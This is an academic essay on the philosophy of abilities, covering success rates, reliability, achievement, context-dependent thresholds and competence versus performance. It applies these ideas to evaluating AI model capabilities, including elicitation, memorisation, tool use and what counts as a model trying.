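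These two cases are among the best evidence against a high stability requirement, but they differ in strength. Crossing the Falls takes hundreds of steps, any of which could end the attempt, so a single crossing is already a long run of successes under changing wind and with tiring muscles. Hitting the bull takes one throw. Kenny's example shows that one performance can be enough *evidence* of an ability, but the ability itself may still consist in more than one success. Bolt is the harder case, because he actually failed on some occasions.

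One response is to ignore how often someone's attempts succeed. Gilbert Ryle wrote in 1949 that people who know how to do something tend to do it well when they do it. Vetter extracts from remarks like this the theory that someone has an ability if she is disposed to succeed when she does the thing at all. On this theory, Bolt can have an ability however rarely he manages to exercise it. But the theory also implies that he has the ability to run 100 metres in under five seconds, because if he were to do so, he would certainly do so successfully.

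### The success view

Jaster takes the relevant situations from possibilism and the link with the will from the conditional analysis, and changes the number of successes that an ability requires. On the resulting *success view*,

> S has the ability to do A if and only if S does A in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which S intends to do A.

(The definition mentions intending because trying may itself be an action. We would then have to explain the ability to try, presumably by what happens when someone tries to try.)

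The proportion in the definition is the *modal success rate*:

modal success rate = (relevant situations in which S intends to do A and does it) / (relevant situations in which S intends to do A)

The success rate is "modal" because it covers merely possible situations. A *track record* is the same fraction for actual situations only. The two can differ greatly. A woman who has thrown only one dart and hit the bullseye has a perfect track record but probably a very low modal success rate. A well-trained lifeguard who has never had to rescue anyone has no track record at rescues, but her modal success rate may be excellent. According to Jaster, a track record is a good guide to the modal rate, but the ability depends only on the modal rate.

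This handles the earlier cases well. Kenny's darts player misses in nearly all the relevant situations. With the cards, my success rate is close to 100% for taking one that is red or black but only about 50% for taking a red one, so I can have the first ability without the second. The golfer's miss is one situation among very many, and it counts no more than the others just because it happened. If we hold fixed the aversion of the man with the sweets, there are no relevant situations in which he intends to take one. His success rate is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so it can't be sufficiently high.

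Whether someone has an ability depends largely on which situations we count as relevant. Fred is good at handstands but has a broken arm. If we hold his muscles and sense of balance fixed and let the state of his arm vary, he succeeds in most of the situations in which he intends to do a handstand. If we hold the broken arm fixed too, he never succeeds. The same obstacle can therefore mask one ability and remove another. The gust of wind masks the golfer's ability to hole putts, but it removes her ability to hole a putt in a wind like that.

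We could keep holding more things fixed until only the actual situation is left. A person who intends to do something then has a success rate of one or zero, depending on whether they do it. Jaster calls this a *particular ability*, and for abilities of this kind Geach was right, at least about intentional acts. People who disagree about whether one success proves an ability may have different sets of situations in mind.

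The success rate an ability requires also varies. Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, observes that we expect a very high rate from a person who can walk or swim, and a lower one from a person who can score a penalty or hit the bull's eye. A defender of the success view can then account for Bolt either by setting the required rate for world records very low or by counting only situations in which he is at his peak, on a fast track and in good weather. Both are reasonable. But because the required rate and the range of situations can be adjusted so freely, the view will fit almost any verdict about a hard case, and we can't use it to determine how much stability an ability requires until somebody has fixed both.

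Another objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises against theories of this sort, is that what a person is able to do should not depend on the interests of whoever is talking about her. There is a good answer for the choice of situations, which is that speakers with different interests pick out different abilities, and Fred has or lacks each of them whatever anyone says. The pass mark is more like the line between tall and short. Fred's success rate is a fact about Fred, but whether it is high enough to count as "being able" partly depends on us. Anyone who finds that unsatisfying has a reason to prefer the degree view, on which the success rate matters but the pass mark doesn't.

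### Abilities that work only in some conditions

The tennis player with no racket has the *general ability* to serve but currently lacks the *specific ability*. On the success view, we hold fixed her lasting features, such as her training, when we assess the general ability, and her present surroundings as well for the specific ability.

How wide a range of conditions she can cope with is another matter. Kittle calls an ability *global* if its owner can exercise it in many kinds of circumstances and *local* if she can exercise it in only a few. Imagine a player who can serve only on a well-kept court, with a good racket, in hardly any wind and with nobody distracting her. Her ability is local, but it is still a general ability, because she has it while she is sitting on a train. A player who can serve in a gale has a more global ability, and she too loses the specific one when she leaves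 her racket at home. (The vocabulary is treacherous. In the 2022 paper Kittle calls global abilities "generic" and local ones "specific", and uses "particular" for abilities that include the opportunity.)

The two distinctions are easy to confuse. Vetter and Jaster, for instance, define general abilities by what someone can do across a large range of circumstances. If we start from that definition, every lasting ability needs robustness, but only because the definition requires it. Kittle makes this complaint about a similar definition by Taylor Cyr and Philip Swenson, which leaves no way to say that someone has a lasting ability that works in only a few conditions.

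People do have abilities that they can exercise only in certain circumstances. Kittle describes four people who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only while listening to music. Marvin needs one particular song, Mary needs heavy metal, Marty needs classical music, and Margot can use any music at all. All four keep their abilities when no music is playing, so they differ in how local their abilities are. The example also counts against the idea that every ability has a set of normal conditions for testing it. Official memory competitions usually take place in near silence, and all four would fail in silence.

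Dan, another of Kittle's characters, is a nervous learner who can drive only on wide, straight roads, in good weather and with no traffic. Jacob needs help moving some heavy boxes down a wide, straight road on a Sunday, when the forecast is fine and the road will be empty. Dan can truthfully tell Jacob that he is able to drive, but Mieko, who has never had a lesson, can't.

On a strong requirement view, an ability has to survive most changes of condition, so neither Dan nor Mieko can drive. That leaves out a real difference between them, which matters to Jacob. A local ability is therefore still an ability, and the strong view is false, at least as a claim about abilities in general.

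Weaker versions of the requirement view survive. When Dan tells Jacob "I'm able to drive", it is true because both of them know which road and which day he means. If he wrote it on an application to a delivery firm, it would be false, or close to it. A defender of the requirement view can say that someone who claims an ability without stated or understood conditions promises success in the conditions the listener will probably meet. Dan also needs some stability within his narrow range. Wide, straight, empty roads still differ in surface, length and camber, and if he went into the ditch on most of them, he wouldn't be able to drive on that kind of road either.

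The range can be very narrow, though. Kittle accepts that a mediocre tennis player could claim the ability to beat a grand slam champion who is anaesthetised, hobbled and seriously ill, and imagines a kidnapper with a grudge who would find it useful to know who has this ability. But this is a different ability from being able to beat grand slam champions in general. Similarly, a man who can clear a five-foot bar only in one freakishly lucky set of circumstances has the ability to clear it in those circumstances, and it doesn't follow that he can clear it in any others. Anyone who succeeds at something has some ability of this kind, if we describe the conditions narrowly enough. But the narrower the conditions, the less useful the claim is to anyone who is not in them.

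### Trouble with intentions and infinities

The success view counts only situations in which the person intends the act, but some people do certain things best when they don't intend to. Jaster's examples include Frieda, who normally walks casually but becomes self-conscious and stiff when she intends to, and Peter, who can play the middle of a piano piece without mistakes only if he starts from the beginning. In reply, Jaster allows a weaker sense of ability, in which the success rate can be measured across situations where the person has some other intention. Frieda has this weaker ability because she walks casually in most situations in which she simply intends to walk, but she lacks the stronger ability to do it on request.

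This is convincing for Frieda, but less so for a poet whom Vetter describes. She sits at her desk for days and writes nothing, and then a poem comes to her while she is washing up. She is a brilliant poet, yet she fails in most of the situations in which she intends to write a poem, nor does she write one in most of the situations in which she intends to wash up. Counting longer attempts would help, since her success rate may be close to 100% if each attempt is a year in which she intends to write a good poem. But Jaster counts only intentions to act right away, so the theory would have to change. The success rate would also depend on how long an attempt may last.

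It is also mathematically difficult to define the proportion of situations in which a person succeeds. For example, each hair on a person's head could be any of infinitely many lengths, so there are infinitely many relevant situations in which she intends to jump, and infinitely many in which she jumps. Dividing one infinity by the other does not give a usable proportion, and the same would be true for somebody who nearly always failed.

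Jaster has two replies. First, nearly every recent theory of abilities or dispositions relies on proportions of possible situations, so the difficulty is not peculiar to the success view. That is fair, but it doesn't solve the difficulty. Second, measure theory, the mathematics of lengths, areas and volumes, can compare infinite sets. Suppose that the wind on a golf course can blow at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, and that our golfer holes a certain putt whenever the speed is below 8. Both ranges contain infinitely many speeds, but one is 8 long and the other 10, so her success rate is 80%. To do this for situations in general, we need a measure of how far apart they are, and John Bigelow suggested in 1976 that their similarity could supply one.

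The choice of measure can change whether someone counts as having an ability. Wind pressure rises with the square of wind speed, so if we space the situations by pressure instead of speed, the golfer succeeds in 64% of the range (8²/10²) instead of 80%. With a pass mark of 70%, she can hole the putt if we measure by speed but not if we measure by pressure, and neither way of spacing the situations is a mistake. Jaster admits that finding the right measure is "far from trivial" and would take another book, and Kittle says that his own account relies on somebody finding a solution.

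If proportions of situations make no sense, Jaster would use probabilities instead. The mix of conditions would then matter as it did for Sol and Astra. With the same stroke, the golfer would have a higher success rate on a sheltered inland course than on an exposed one by the sea.

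## Best performance and range of circumstances as two measures of ability

A golfer either holes a putt or misses it, so a success rate tells us most of what we want to know about their ability to hole it. But if one pianist stumbles through a sonata and another plays it beautifully, and both finish, counting successes would not distinguish them. An account of ability therefore has to cover the quality of a performance as well as the rate of success.

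The philosopher Millikan (2009), in *The Nature of Abilities*, mentions a small child who said she wasn't learning to play the violin, because she already knew how, and was learning to play it better. For a violinist, getting better means giving a more polished performance. But people can also get better by learning to do the same thing in more circumstances, even if the result is no better than before. For example, they can learn to drive safely on ice, or to peel potatoes neatly with an ordinary knife when there is no peeler.

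Millikan counts this as improving an ability rather than gaining a new one, because the aim stays the same. A rower who keeps a straight line in a crosswind is usually just aiming to row straight, and the crosswind is incidental. But if she goes out specifically to row straight across a wind, the wind is part of her aim, and she fails if the air is still. By the same test, Jane's mile in very cold water is a further task only if the cold is part of her aim.

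### Achievement and reliability

Jaster turns Millikan's distinction into two dimensions along which abilities come in degrees. *Achievement* is the quality of the performance someone can deliver. *Reliability* is the range of possible situations in which she delivers it, which the modal success rate measures. We usually judge an archer's ability to hit a target by reliability alone. We usually judge a pianist's ability to play a certain piece only by achievement, and rank the finer player higher even if she can perform in far fewer circumstances. We judge a weather forecaster by both, since we care how precise the forecasts are and how often they are right.

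Reliability in this sense is broader than Millikan's "more circumstances" because it includes both consistency under the same conditions and robustness across different ones. Suppose an archer used to hit the target with half her shots in still air and now hits it with nine in ten, but shoots as badly as before in wind. Jaster would call her more reliable, even though she hasn't learned to shoot in any new conditions.

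Achievement also raises questions about stability, because changed conditions can lower the quality of a performance long before they prevent it. Jaster imagines two equally good pianists, one of whom has drunk too much coffee and is a little shaky. She can still play a difficult piece, so her success rate doesn't drop, but she plays it less well than the other pianist.

Millikan also describes a third kind of improvement, which Jaster sets aside for simplicity: people learn to recognise when they will succeed. Adults need rescuing from the water less often than children, partly because they know better when to stay out of it. This is a problem for a success rate that counts only the situations in which someone intends to act. Suppose that 20 of 100 winter mornings are icy. Anna can't drive on ice, so she stays at home on those mornings and gets to work on the other 80, a success rate of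 100%. Ben sets out every morning and slides off the road on five of the icy ones, so his rate is 95%. Anna has the better rate, although Ben can get to work on 15 more mornings. If she learned to drive on ice, her rate would still be 100%.

Jaster could reply that the modal success rate also covers situations that never come up, including those in which Anna unwisely sets out on the ice. Adding 20 of these lowers her rate to 80% and correctly puts Ben ahead. But then her good judgement about ice has no effect on her rate.

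Storrs-Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, finds a related gap in measures like Jaster's. In one example, Emma has no aversion to red sweets, but there is a small chance that a mental processing error will stop her from trying to take one. If she tries, she is certain to succeed, so her success rate over the situations in which she tries is 100%, even though she is not certain to take a sweet. Storrs-Fox is writing only about what someone can do on a particular occasion, but the same gap appears in everyday life. For example, a man who often forgets to try to take his pills is not reliable at taking them, even if he succeeds every time he tries.

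Kikkert proposes dividing reliability into *local control* and *global availability*. A learner driver may park with local control, meaning that she would still have succeeded if the situation had been slightly different. But if she can park in only a few kinds of situation, parking is not very globally available to her. Rolling a number below six with a fair die is globally available, since anyone can do it almost anywhere five times out of six, but nobody controls the result. A high success rate may therefore not be enough for an ability in the demanding sense.

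Kikkert also argues that control requires success in all of the most similar situations, not just most of them, because small risks add up. If a translator has a 99% chance of getting each sentence right, and the errors are independent, her chance of getting all 200 sentences of a text right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If she produces a perfect translation, luck has played a large part.

### The best, the average and the worst result

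To compare people on achievement, Jaster gives each performance a value between 0 and 1. An ideal performance gets 1, and one too poor to count as doing the thing at all gets 0. What counts as ideal varies, since some listeners want a flawless performance and others want verve. Even if we agree on the values, we can combine them in several ways.

We sometimes compare two pianists only by the best that each can play. A record producer who can keep the best of twenty takes has good reason to do this. Similarly, people who test AI systems can either count the best of several attempts or require all of them to succeed.

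Jaster thinks that a hedge fund manager's average performance usually matters. Someone who takes huge risks, occasionally wins a fortune and loses heavily most of the time is not better than a colleague who makes a few per cent on each transaction. Which average to use still depends on the purpose. A manager who gains 60% in half of all years and loses 40% in the other half has a simple average gain of 10% a year. But an investor who leaves £100 in the fund for five good years and five bad ones ends up with about £82, because each pair of years multiplies the money by 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96. A manager who makes 3% every year would turn the same £100 into about £134.

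Jaster's third case is an emergency doctor. In some contexts, we may think a doctor better if fewer patients die, even if fewer also recover completely. Jaster suggests that we judge by the lowest value here. Taken literally, that can't be quite right, because a doctor who loses one patient in a thousand has the same worst result, a death, as one who loses every second patient. We care about how often the result falls below a certain level, which is a question of reliability.

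A best result can also be due to luck. In Kenny's example, a hopeless darts player's best throw is a bull, just like a champion's. Over a wide enough range of possible situations, almost everyone will have a fluke as their best result and a disaster as their worst. A high or low percentile is safer to use than the best or worst result. Laban and colleagues, for example, use a model's 90th-percentile score to measure its aptitude.

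### Combining the two dimensions

Jaster offers a toy formula for combining the two dimensions:

SR = (m × R) + (n × A)

Here R is reliability, A is achievement, m and n are weights for how much we care about each, and SR is the resulting weighted success rate. We set n to 0 if only reliability matters, and m to 0 if only achievement matters.

Suppose pianist X plays a piece perfectly in three out of ten relevant situations and can't play it at all in the other seven. Pianist Y plays it in all ten, always at a quality of 0.6. If we measure achievement by the best performance, X has R = 0.3 and A = 1, and Y has R = 1 and A = 0.6. A record producer might choose m = 0.2 and n = 0.8:

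X: (0.2 × 0.3) + (0.8 × 1) = 0.86

Y: (0.2 × 1) + (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.68

A restaurant that needs a pianist every night might give achievement and range equal weights of 0.5. X then scores 0.65 and Y scores 0.80, so the order reverses. If the weights add up to 1, X scores higher whenever the weight on achievement is above about 0.64.

The choice of weights also affects whether stability counts as part of a capability. If we set m to 0 and go by the best performance, stability makes no difference, as on the separate-property view. Any m above zero makes stability part of ability, as on the degree view. The formula can't express a strict requirement, though, because a good enough best performance can make up for almost any lack of stability. With the producer's weights, a pianist who played perfectly in only one of a hundred situations would still score 0.80 and beat Y.

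A more serious flaw appears when we replace the best performance with the average. For simplicity, Jaster works with the average over all the situations in which the person intends to act, and scores a situation 0 if she doesn't perform. That counts reliability twice. Let q be the average quality of the performances that do take place. The average over all situations is then R × q, and the formula becomes

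SR = (m × R) + (n × R × q) = R × (m + nq)

X's average is now 0.3, because seven of the ten values are zeros. Y's is still 0.6.

| Weights | Achievement measured by | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.2, n = 0.8 | best performance | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| m = 0.5, n = 0.5 | best performance | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| m = 0.2, n = 0.8 | average, with failures as 0 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| m = 0.5, n = 0.5 | average, with failures as 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

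With this average, X scores 0.30 for any weights that add up to 1. Even if we set m to 0, so that reliability should not matter, X scores lower than Y (0.3 against 0.6), entirely because of the performances that did not happen.

Averaging only over the performances that take place would make X's achievement 1 again, but it can reward someone for playing worse, which no sensible measure of ability should do. Imagine a pianist who plays perfectly in three situations and dreadfully, at 0.1, in the other seven. Her reliability is 1 and her average is 0.37, so her score under the producer's weights is about 0.50. If her bad performances got slightly worse, so that they no longer counted as playing the piece, her numbers would be the same as X's and her score would rise to 0.86.

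It seems better to drop the separate term for reliability and use only the average over all situations. That average already rises when someone plays better or in more situations, and it never rises when she plays worse. Anyone who cares mostly about brilliance can give ordinary playing a lower score. If Y's performances earn 0.25 instead of 0.6, X scores higher, 0.30 to 0.25. Jaster already lets the context decide what a performance is worth, so this is a small change. It also keeps the idea of a weighted proportion, which Jaster says matters more than the details of the toy model.

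Instead of giving each pianist a single number, we can also ask how often each one reaches a given standard. X reaches every standard, up to perfection, in 30% of situations. Y reaches every standard up to 0.6 in all situations, and never reaches anything higher. If we plot how often a pianist reaches each standard, the area under the curve is their average performance over all situations, which is 0.3 for X and 0.6 for Y. Someone hiring for a particular job only needs to know how often each pianist reaches the standard that job requires. Y is the better choice for background music at 0.5, but can't do a job that requires at least 0.9, which X can do in 30% of situations.

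### How context sets the pass mark

So far, this only tells us how able someone is, but in everyday life we also say simply that someone can or can't do a thing. Jaster describes a person who has driven once or twice and gets from one place to another without running anyone over, but otherwise drives extremely badly. If asked whether she can drive, she can truthfully say yes when somebody needs a car moved to another space in an empty car park, and no when it has to go across a crowded city. Jaster explains the difference by proposing that the context sets a threshold on the scale of ability, and that a person has the ability if she is above it.

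In this example, the city differs from the car park both in its traffic and in how well she needs to drive. To isolate the effect of the threshold, we have to keep the journeys the same. Suppose a man gets across the city without hitting anything on 97 trips out of 100. A neighbour who wants a sofa delivered will say that he can drive, but a school that needs someone to take a bus full of children through the same streets may say that he can't, or not well enough to count.

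The two answers revive the worry that what someone is able to do should not depend on who is talking about him. The word "tall" helps to answer it. On the analysis that Syrett (2010), in *Meaning and Context in Gradable Adjectives*, describes as common, something is tall if its height exceeds a standard that depends on the context, something like the average for whatever we are comparing it with. Jaster's example is a boy called Lasse, who is tall for his kindergarten but not tall when he is straining to reach a window sill. One speaker can say that he is tall and another that he isn't without contradicting each other, because they are using the word for different properties. Similarly, the neighbour and the school are asking about different standards, and the man meets one but not the other, whatever anybody wants.

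This reply depends on the standard being part of what the speaker says. *Vagueness, Context Dependence and Interest Relativity* (Kennedy 2006) summarises a different account of "tall", proposed by Delia Graff Fara. On her account, being tall means having significantly more height than some norm, and what is significant depends partly on our interests. The word stands for the same property each time, but whether Lasse has that property can change with our interests. If "can drive" worked like this, the objection would be partly right. The man could lose the ability to drive because people's interests had changed, although he drove exactly as before. Jaster's version doesn't have this consequence, which is a reason to prefer it for abilities.

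Speakers can't put the threshold just anywhere, either. Stalnaker (2018), in *Diagnosing Sorites arguments*, discusses Fara's example of a collector who keeps red paintings in one room and orange ones in another, then receives a canvas that shades from red into orange and wants to cut it in two. She can partly decide where red ends, but the paintings she has already hung limit her choice, because anything redder than a red painting must also be red. Similarly, a school that accepts one driver can't, by the same standard, turn down another who does at least as well on every journey.

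The comparison with "tall" is limited, because people who disagree about who is tall can still settle who is taller with a tape measure. But interests affect how we rank X and Y as well as where we set the pass mark. If the pass mark is 0.7 and we go by best performances, the producer's weights imply that X can play the piece and Y can't, while equal weights imply the opposite. "Big" is a closer comparison. One city can have more people and another more land, so which is bigger depends on what we want to know.

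A pianist who played at 0.7 in all ten situations would be better than Y by any reasonable measure, whatever the purpose, because she would play better every time. Whether X is better than Y depends on what the playing is for.

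## Which failures count against a capability

The scores for pianists X and Y counted every failure, whatever the reason. But if some of X's failures happened because the piano had broken strings, nobody would think less of her playing for those. This is a serious objection to counting stability as part of a capability, because a failure may show only that the conditions were bad, not that the system lacks anything. Yet if we could explain away every failure in this way, instability would never count against a capability, so we need a way to tell which failures count.

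### Competence and performance

Linguists have a well-known version of the objection. Chomsky, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), separates *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of their language, from *performance*, their use of it in concrete situations. Ordinary speech is full of false starts, broken rules and changes of plan mid-sentence. Chomsky attributed these errors to limited memory, distraction and wandering attention, not to ignorance of the language. He regarded such factors as irrelevant to grammar and made linguistics the study of an ideal speaker who is free of them.

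"The cat that the dog that the girl owned chased escaped" is a grammatical sentence, but most people get lost in it. They know the rules, but the sentence exceeds what they can hold in memory. With a pencil and some patience, they can work out that the girl owned the dog and the dog chased the cat. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, contrasts failures like this with those of English speakers who understand nothing when they hear Mandarin because they don't know the language.

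Competence in Chomsky's sense, however, is a kind of knowledge, and it differs from capability because people can know how something is done without being able to do it. Most adults know how to multiply two six-digit numbers, but very few can do it in their heads, mainly because their memory is limited. Their failure counts against the claim that they can do the multiplication mentally, but not against the claim that they know the method.

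### Fair comparisons

Psychologists who study infants and animals often have to decide whether a failure is superficial. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea things fall. But when they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on a surface, as if the floating surprised them. Firestone suggests they drop toys because they can't control their hands well.

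Sometimes the excuse for a failure turns out to be wrong. Chimpanzees raised around people don't learn to speak, possibly because their vocal tracts can't make the sounds. To get around this, researchers had a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky grow up with a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which his vocal tract could not explain.

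Firestone wants researchers to take the same care with machines, and describes three ways to do it. One is to give the machine a human limitation. Engineers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no change, yet an image-recognition program switches its label from "orange" to "power drill". The program receives the exact digital file, while people see the picture through the limited optics of the eye, so their different responses don't necessarily mean that they process images very differently. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several programs, then looked for alterations that still fooled the programs. These alterations also fooled people. When the researchers changed a picture of a cat until the programs labelled it a dog, people who saw it briefly took it for a dog too.

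Researchers can also test people under a machine's limitation. Some programs label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" with high confidence, but they can only choose labels from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a short list of labels, people picked the program's label more often than chance.

The remaining way is to fit the task to each participant. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks below a critical size, when their accuracy drops suddenly. Programs seemed to get worse gradually when researchers used patches they had selected by testing people. When another team selected patches by testing the programs, the programs' accuracy dropped suddenly too.

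None of these adjustments explains away a failure that Kim and colleagues reported in 2018. They trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all nine performed at or near chance. For one problem of this kind, people need about six examples, but the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. The people did not have better labels or pictures that suited them, and even ducklings can learn similar distinctions. Firestone concludes that networks of this type really did lack something. (The result doesn't tell us about systems with a different design.)

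These cases suggest that anyone who blames the conditions for a failure should remove the supposed obstacle and see whether the failure goes away. The same rule should apply to people. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner warns against "anthropofabulation", which means scoring animals or machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do. A tester who excuses people's lapses of attention but counts every slip by a model makes this mistake.

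### Kevin and the Ming vases

Harding and Sharadin build the distinction between competence and performance into their account of what AI models can do. In their main example, we want to know whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. To find out, we need some vases, a rule for scoring his answers, and background conditions, such as the lighting, the time he gets with each vase and whether he may touch the glaze. The simplest test would be to hand him one vase and credit him with the ability if he judges it correctly. They use the faults of this test to motivate three requirements for any account of capability.

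The first is *reliability*. Kevin might be lucky with one vase, so we need to know how he does with many. For the machine case, Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each word fragment at random, with equal chances for all. UNIFORM could produce any answer that a real language model gives. If its vocabulary has 50,000 fragments and "57" is one of them, it will begin its reply to "What is 23 + 34?" with the right number once in 50,000 attempts, on average. But it would be absurd to say that UNIFORM can add, and Harding and Sharadin think very few claims about its abilities are true.

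Harding and Sharadin also require an account of capability to separate *competence from performance*. Kevin doesn't lose his ability when he is distracted or the room is dark. Similarly, a model's scores can rise when researchers reword the prompt, add worked examples or change how they split the text into fragments. They say that in such cases the capability stays the same and only the method of bringing it out changes.

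Their last requirement is *non-coincidence*. Kevin might judge every vase correctly without detecting forgeries. He might have seen all the vases before and memorised their labels, or he might be separating worn vases from well-preserved ones in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones.

BERT, a Google language model from 2018, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues found that simple shortcuts explained much of its success, such as answering yes whenever the sentences had enough words in common. When they wrote examples where these shortcuts gave wrong answers, BERT did much worse. Another team found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of questions about cause and effect.

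Harding and Sharadin say that many AI researchers use a definition that meets only the first two requirements. On this definition, a model can do a task if and only if it reliably succeeds under *some* set of background conditions. Failing in a dark room then doesn't count against Kevin, because he only has to succeed in a well-lit one. But if he has memorised every vase in the test, he reliably succeeds, so he wrongly counts as able to detect forgeries.

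Prompts make the problem worse. Since any procedure can serve as a prompting strategy, one could work out the answer and add it to the question: "What is 23 + 34? The answer is 57." Any model that can copy a number will then reliably give the right sum, so the definition implies that it can add.

### What it means for a model to try

To rule out such cases, Harding and Sharadin add a condition modelled on the conditional analysis of human abilities. They hold that a model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which the following holds reliably across questions: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task, the output is a success. They describe a model whose output is directed at the task as "trying", but they don't assume that models have intentions. The word is mostly a convenient label for a kind of explanation.

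Under one proposed behavioural test, an output counts as an attempt at addition if it changes when we change the numbers and stays the same when we change only the wording. A model instructed to output 57 whatever we ask fails the test, because it still answers 57 when we replace 23 with 24. A model that copies a supplied answer also fails if we change the question and leave the supplied answer alone, but it would pass if we let the prompting strategy insert the new answer.

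Testers then discard the outputs that aren't attempts and check how often the rest succeed. Separating trying from succeeding explains some familiar effects of training and prompting. For example, a model trained on human feedback to refuse harmful requests usually attempts harmful tasks less often, but would succeed about as often as before if it did try. Worked examples in a prompt can help a model attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step raises its chance of success when it tries.

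Harding and Sharadin admit that the behavioural test can't separate two capabilities that always produce the same outputs, so it can't be used to determine whether a model really understands language or only tracks which words tend to occur together. Researchers may have to look inside the model to find out. The test also has a problem with a model trained so effectively that it never tries to write hate speech, whatever anyone asks. We might want to say that the model has lost the ability, even though it would succeed if it tried. Lehrer's red sweets raise the same difficulty, and Harding and Sharadin would solve it by requiring that some action which leads to success is practically available to the model.

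### Revealing a capability and supplying one

*Elicitation* means getting a system to show a capability it already has. Turning on the light for Kevin is a simple example. Harding and Sharadin want to compare models by testing each under the background conditions in which it does best, because a prompt that suits one model may worsen another's performance.

This is fair in principle, but searching for the best conditions also finds lucky ones. A model that guesses at random on ten true-or-false questions has about a 1% chance of getting nine or more right. If we try 50 prompts, and the model guesses afresh for each, the chance that at least one prompt scores that well is about 42%. Testers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring the result on another.

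It is harder to tell when help adds something new. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, discuss this for the training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of text. They define a model's *accessible support* as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with limited attempts, computing power and other resources. Training elicits a capability when it makes those behaviours more frequent, and creates one when it adds new behaviours to the set.

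Elicitation in this sense can look dramatic. A common kind of training rewards good answers and penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If *a* and *b* are two possible answers, the ideal result of this training is

new odds of *a* against *b* = old odds × exp((reward for *a* − reward for *b*) / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives the right answer once in 100 attempts and the same wrong answer otherwise, so the odds of the right answer are 1 to 99. With a reward of 1 for the right answer, 0 for the wrong one, and β = 0.1, the odds are multiplied by about 22,000. The model now gives the right answer more than 99% of the time. Li and Liu would still call this elicitation, as long as 100 attempts or so was within the budget, because the model could already produce the answer.

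UNIFORM shows a problem with using accessible support to separate revealing a capability from supplying one. In principle, the same kind of training could make UNIFORM answer sums correctly almost every time. But UNIFORM starts with equal odds for every answer, so the formula makes its new odds depend entirely on the rewards. All the information about addition in the trained model would have come from whoever marked the answers. Yet with a budget of several hundred thousand attempts per question, UNIFORM could probably have produced "57" before training, so the training would count as elicitation. Li and Liu accept that accessible support depends on the budget. It is therefore a poor measure of what was already in a model, though it is useful for measuring what a developer can get out of one.

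Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much information training puts into a model. For each training example, they calculate the number of bits needed to encode the right answer using the model's predictions before it learns from that example. They subtract the average number of bits the finished model needs per new example, then add up the differences.

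Imagine two models that both fail a task at first and do equally well after 1,000 examples. One needs six extra bits for each of the first ten examples and none after that, a total of 60 bits. For the other, the extra bits fall steadily from six to zero over all 1,000 examples, a total of about 3,000. Training seems to have mostly revealed a capability in the first model and taught one to the second. A low total isn't proof, though, because a single example can remove a great deal of uncertainty about the underlying rule, as Donoway and colleagues point out. Kevin, for example, could learn to spot the forgeries from one sentence telling him that they all have a chipped foot.

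### Where the system ends

When a model uses a tool, it can be unclear which system we are testing. A language model with a calculator can multiply numbers it could not multiply alone. Harding and Sharadin would normally count the calculator as a background condition. But they also say that a feature can count as part of the model if it stays fixed in every evaluation, and that very complex additions may create a new model. So we can treat the calculator as part of the system or as outside help, depending on what we want to know.

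It is reasonable either to count the calculator as part of the system or to exclude it, as long as we are consistent. A buyer who will always have the calculator wants to know how the combined system performs, so for that buyer a calculator failure is a system failure. A developer can't fairly include the calculator when it helps and exclude it when it breaks.

*LLM Capability Limits* (2026) distinguishes prompting, steering or fine-tuning a model, which can expose different parts of its latent behaviour, from giving it new observations or retrieved documents, which can change what it is able to do. Li and Liu similarly list tools and new information among the things that can extend a model's abilities. But a prompt can contain a whole textbook, so the distinction should depend on what the help contributes, not on whether it comes from a prompt or a tool.

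### Dark rooms, tired judges and untrained judges

The philosopher Ernest Sosa divides a competence into three parts, which helps sort failures. Carter, in *Virtue Epistemology, Enhancement and Control*, explains the division with Sosa's example of a driver. The *seat* of her competence is in her brain, nervous system and body, and she keeps it even when she is asleep or drunk. To be in the right *shape*, she must be awake, sober and alert. Her *situation* includes the road surface and the light. She has the complete competence to drive well only when all three are in order.

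Kevin might fail because the room is dark (his situation), because he has been awake all night (his shape), or because nobody has taught him about Ming vases (the seat). Only the last failure counts against what Sosa calls Kevin's innermost competence, but in all three cases Kevin lacks the complete competence at that moment. In *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa* (2016), Sosa says that complete competence comes in degrees, which depend on factors such as distance, light, tiredness and skill.

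To test whether a driver has an innermost competence, we ask whether she would drive reliably enough in proper shape and a proper situation. Carter points out that we don't ask how she would do on a slippery road without enough oxygen. According to a review of Sosa's book *Epistemology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sosa thinks that what counts as proper depends on what a community cares about. We don't test whether people can drive underwater after a gallon of wine, because nobody values driving well in those conditions.

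The conditions under which someone exercises a capability don't have to be stable. A basketball player who scores in a lit gymnasium deserves full credit for the shot even if the lights nearly went out. She may need to score reliably when the lights are on, but keeping them on isn't part of her skill.

The division fits language models less neatly. The model's learned parameters are the obvious seat, and its tools and the contents of an inbox belong to its situation. But the parameters have no equivalent of fatigue, so it's unclear what would count as shape. Perhaps the closest is the text already accumulated in a conversation. We also have to decide which situations are proper. Someone testing whether an agent can operate an app may see an email from a friend who wants a different password as a slippery road, but such an email is ordinary for an agent that handles people's mail.

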